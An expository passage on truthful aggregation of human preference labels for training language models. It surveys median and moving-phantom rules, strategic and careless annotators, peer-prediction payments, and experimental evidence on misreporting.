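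The positions of the phantoms determine how the rule behaves. With an odd number of people, putting half the phantoms at 0 and half at 1 gives the ordinary median. Spacing them evenly gives the *uniform phantom* rule, which for five people places them at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. If three people are certain of A and two are certain of B, the ordinary median is 100%, but the uniform phantom rule gives 60%, the share of people who favour A. The uniform phantom rule is the only one of Moulin's kind that always matches this share when everyone is certain.

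The uniform phantom rule can still give a result far from the linear pool. If half of annotators report 50% and half report 100%, the linear pool is 75% but the rule gives 50%, so the target reward gap falls from 1.10 to zero. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals with Proportionality Guarantees* (Caragiannis, Christodoulou and Protopapas, 2022) proves that this 25-point difference is the largest possible for the rule, and that no truthful rule has a smaller worst case.

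With three or more answers, rescaling the medians to sum to 1 can bring back the incentive to lie. Freeman and colleagues solve this with *moving phantoms*, which all start at 0 and rise together until the medians sum to 1.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Second person | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Third person | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Linear pool | 47% | 33% | 20% |
| Moving phantoms | 40% | 40% | 20% |

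Here the phantoms stop at 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. For A, the median of these four numbers and the reports 0, 0.5 and 0.9 is 0.4. The result is truthful, but A no longer leads B.

The proof that an annotator can't gain by lying has two steps. In the first, the phantoms stay fixed, so a false report can only move each median away from the annotator's ideal or leave it unchanged. In the second, the phantoms move until the medians sum to 1 again. This may bring the result back towards her ideal, but by no more than the first step moved it away. Distance is measured as the sum of the absolute differences over all the answers.

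This example uses Freeman and colleagues' *independent markets* rule, which keeps the phantoms evenly spaced as they rise. Another version minimises people's total distance from the result, but it can behave like majority voting. If 100 people put everything on A and 99 put everything on B, it gives A 100%, while independent markets gives A 50.3%. However, it is the only moving-phantom rule whose result can never be changed to make someone better off without making someone else worse off, so developers have to choose between that property and proportional results.

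Choosing a different truthful rule doesn't avoid the loss of accuracy. *Truthful Budget Aggregation* (de Berg, Freeman and colleagues, 2024) presents truthful rules outside the moving-phantom family but proves that they have the same limitation. With m answers, for some sets of reports, every truthful rule that is continuous and treats all people alike and all answers alike differs from the linear pool by at least (m − 1)/m, summed across the answers. For three answers the sum is at least 2/3, so at least a third of the probability ends up on different answers. This is a loss of accuracy only if the developer wanted the linear pool.

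The guarantee for three or more answers also depends on how people measure distance. Caragiannis and colleagues note that moving phantoms can stop being truthful under more general preferences. *Optimal Budget Aggregation with Star-Shaped Preferences* (Brandt 2024) considers people who care about the ratios between a result and their ideal. This may describe a sophisticated annotator better, because ratios of probabilities determine reward gaps.

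Even a truthful rule doesn't guarantee truthful reports. Rollmann, in *Voting over Resource Allocation*, points out that the median has many equilibria, including some that are bad for everyone. If five people all believe 60% but all report 20%, the median is 20% and no one can change it alone, so no one gains or loses by being the only one to report honestly.

### When annotators care about the finished model

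The rules above protect one pair at a time, but a label on one pair can also change the model's answers elsewhere. Someone who wants to influence a chatbot cares about its behaviour after training, so they may consider those effects when they label. Kleine Buening and colleagues study this problem with annotators whose rewards are weighted sums of an answer's features.

One of their examples shows how an annotator can gain by lying about something she doesn't care about. We can call the two features accuracy and warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, while answer B scores 0.75 on accuracy and 0 on warmth. The first annotator cares only about accuracy and the second only about warmth. If both are honest, A has the higher total reward, 1 versus 0.75. But if the first annotator pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes accuracy, A's total falls to 0.5 and B wins. The first annotator's true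 reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the second's falls from 0.5 to 0.

They prove that MaxMin-RLHF, which protects the worst-off group, is also open to manipulation. They also prove that, with k annotators, any strategyproof method can be forced down to 1/k of the best achievable average reward. The proof treats training as an election and uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Under that theorem, a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow one voter or only ever choose between two fixed options, and either kind of rule can produce a model that nearly everyone dislikes.

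To get around this, they assume that the developer can adjust every feature independently, for example by making answers warmer without making them less accurate. Their method, *Pessimistic Median of MLEs*, fits separate reward weights to each annotator's comparisons and takes the median weight for each feature. It then chooses the language model with the best guaranteed reward, given the uncertainty in those weights. The most an annotator can gain by lying is roughly proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons from each person. Some gain remains possible because errors in estimating the weights can shift the medians.

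If everyone is honest, the shortfall in average reward is at most on the order of

√(d/k) + k · √(d/n)

leaving out logarithms and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the best model's answers. More annotators reduce the first term but increase the second, so doubling k requires four times as many comparisons from each person to keep the second term the same. The first term also relies on the median weight being close to the mean. In the earlier Pell Grant example, the mean gap is +0.4 but the median is −1, so a median rule would leave the grant out, just as ordinary training does.

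Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, also assume that rewards are weighted sums of features, but reach a more favourable conclusion about ordinary training on anonymous votes. They prove that a method is strategyproof if it uses only which side each person favours on each question and never moves away from a side because someone switched towards it. Ordinary training approaches such a method when annotators always vote for the side they favour. If everyone also labels the same share of each kind of question, ordinary training has the same average effect as a *random dictatorship*, which answers each question the way a randomly chosen annotator would.

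Votes are safe in this model because annotators can't use them to exaggerate their preferences. Soft labels carry more information, which makes them attractive when people disagree but also easier to manipulate. An annotator who mildly prefers A can only vote for A, but if the developer asks for a probability, she can report 100%.

Even votes can sometimes be manipulated, though. The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites Siththaranjan and colleagues for the point that ranking by Borda count can reward misreporting. In the earlier example, 60% of annotators rank the answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, so B has a higher Borda count than A, 70% against 60%. If slightly more than a third of A's supporters falsely vote for C over B, B's count drops below 60% and A comes first.

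The two results are consistent because they assume different uses of the reward model. Wojtowicz and colleagues consider a model that chooses between two options at a time, with probabilities that reflect the votes, and that faces the same mix of questions as in training. In the Borda example, the language model produces whichever answer scores highest. Real training is somewhere in between, and a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting model brings it closer to the Borda case.

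Random dictatorship ignores how strongly people feel, so it can do arbitrarily badly when a few people care intensely and a large majority cares slightly in the other direction. Wojtowicz and colleagues measured this loss on people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. The loss was a limited fraction of the best achievable welfare on all four datasets, because this pattern of preferences did not arise. On the chatbot data, with 2,387 annotators, some people were still worse off than if the model had chosen at random, but this also happened under ordinary training and under maximising average reward.

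*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) argues that most payment schemes cover only a single round, but workers who return can misreport now to gain influence later. For example, if the developer gives more weight to annotators with a good record, someone could answer honestly for months and then misreport on the questions she cares about. However, *The Alignment Game* (2025) proves that two parties who repeatedly curate a model's outputs can never gain by misreporting their rewards, so conclusions about misreporting depend heavily on the assumed process.

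### Careless annotators

A careless annotator isn't trying to move the result anywhere. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, assume that annotators judge some pairs carefully and flip a coin on the rest. If a fraction η of judgments are careful and a share p of people prefer A, the chance of a vote for A is

ηp + (1 − η)/2

With p = 0.7 and η = 0.8, this is 0.66, so the reward gap shrinks from 0.85 to 0.66. Carelessness pulls labels towards 50%, whereas a manipulator usually pushes them towards 0% or 100%. Strategyproof rules don't prevent carelessness, because they remove the benefit of lying but not the effort of reading two long answers.

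Companies usually check annotators against experts. Liu and colleagues argue that this works poorly for preferences, because a careful annotator may have different tastes from the expert. On a pair where people split 70–30, two careful people agree only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, while someone flipping a coin agrees with a careful person 50% of the time. This difference reaches twice the standard error after about 156 such checks.

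They propose checking whether each annotator makes the same choice when shown the same pair again. If careful annotators always did, four repeated pairs would be enough by the same standard. If they repeat their choices only 68% of the time, the rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, about 31 repeats are needed, still far fewer than 156. This check doesn't detect manipulation, however, because someone who always votes for answers that favour her political party will pass. Someone who always picks the longer answer without reading either will also pass.

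The results of these checks can determine pay. Liu and colleagues compare a bonus for passing a threshold with pay that rises in proportion to measured quality. Both achieve less than a company could if it observed quality perfectly. With n checks, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for the bonus and 1/n for proportional pay, and no other contract improves on the 1/n rate. Increasing the number of checks from 100 to 400 cuts the shortfall to about 44% of its previous size with a bonus and to 25% with proportional pay.

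This reverses an earlier result that Liu and colleagues cite, in which bonuses were best and the shortfall shrank exponentially. That result assumed that workers choose among a few distinct levels of effort. If they can reduce their effort slightly, a bonus threshold is less effective, because slightly worse work barely changes the chance of passing.

Unpaid users need a different approach. *Users as Annotators* (2025) uses known performance differences between models to decide which users' feedback to keep and how much weight to give it.

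### Paying for honest probabilities

When a probability is a forecast, a *proper scoring rule* can give annotators their highest expected score for reporting what they believe. One such rule gives a score of 1 − (y − r)², where r is the reported probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the chance is 70% expects a score of 0.79 for reporting 70%, 0.75 for reporting 50% and 0.70 for reporting 100%.

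The rule needs an outcome y. For a forecast of how users would vote, one randomly chosen user's vote is enough. An annotator's own strength of preference has no such outcome, and paying her according to someone else's vote would encourage her to forecast other people's tastes instead of reporting her own.

*Peer prediction* replaces the missing outcome with another annotator's report. Liu and colleagues list several such schemes from crowdsourcing. Simply paying people to agree doesn't work, because annotators who know their taste is unusual earn more by hiding it.

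Miller and co-authors proposed a more careful method in 2005. It treats each person's report as evidence about how others will answer, and scores the forecast that this evidence implies. Suppose that either 40% or 10% of people prefer A, with equal probability. Someone who prefers A should expect a random peer to prefer A with probability 34%, while someone who prefers B should expect 22%. The developer converts a report of "A" into a forecast of 34% and a report of "B" into 22%, then pays by the scoring rule above. A person who prefers A earns more by reporting it, even though she expects most people to disagree with her.

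The annotator's expected advantage from honesty is only (0.34 − 0.22)² = 0.014, which may not be worth the effort of reading the answers. The developer also has to know how common each taste might be. If everyone else always reports "A", an annotator earns the most by reporting "A" too.

Dasgupta and Ghosh addressed this last problem in 2013 by subtracting the rate at which two people's answers match on unrelated questions from the rate at which they match on shared ones. Two people who always say "A" agree 100% of the time on both, so they earn nothing. If careful annotators agree on 68% of shared pairs and 50% of unrelated ones, their pay is proportional to the difference of 18 percentage points. These payments reward effort only if tastes overlap. If an annotator's opinion on a question doesn't help predict anyone else's, comparing people's answers can't distinguish a sincere answer from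 a coin flip.

### Do annotators misreport on purpose?

No published study appears to show paid annotators misreporting preferences to steer a language model. Most work on manipulation assumes they might and derives the consequences.

The best experimental evidence comes from budget decisions. In *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems. A Laboratory Experiment*, Puppe and Rollmann (2021) had people divide money among public projects under either a plain average or a rescaled median. Under the average, people exaggerated, as theory predicts, when the best strategy was easy to see. Results for the median were more mixed, and Caragiannis and colleagues report that people were frequently sincere even though the rescaled median doesn't fully remove the incentive to misreport. The experiment shows that people will exploit an average if they understand it and care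 about the result.

Most paid annotators have little reason to do either. They usually don't know how the developer combines the labels, and each supplies only a small part of the data. Users who volunteer feedback on a product they rely on probably have a stronger motive, as do organised groups that want a chatbot to take their side. Park and colleagues compare the problem to online ratings, where people give extreme scores to move the average.

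Noisy labels are much better documented than strategic misreporting. Liu and colleagues cite work that found noise rates above 20% in many preference datasets, though some of what researchers count as noise may be honest disagreement. For a developer using paid annotators, repeated pairs are therefore likely to be a better first step than a strategyproof pooling rule.
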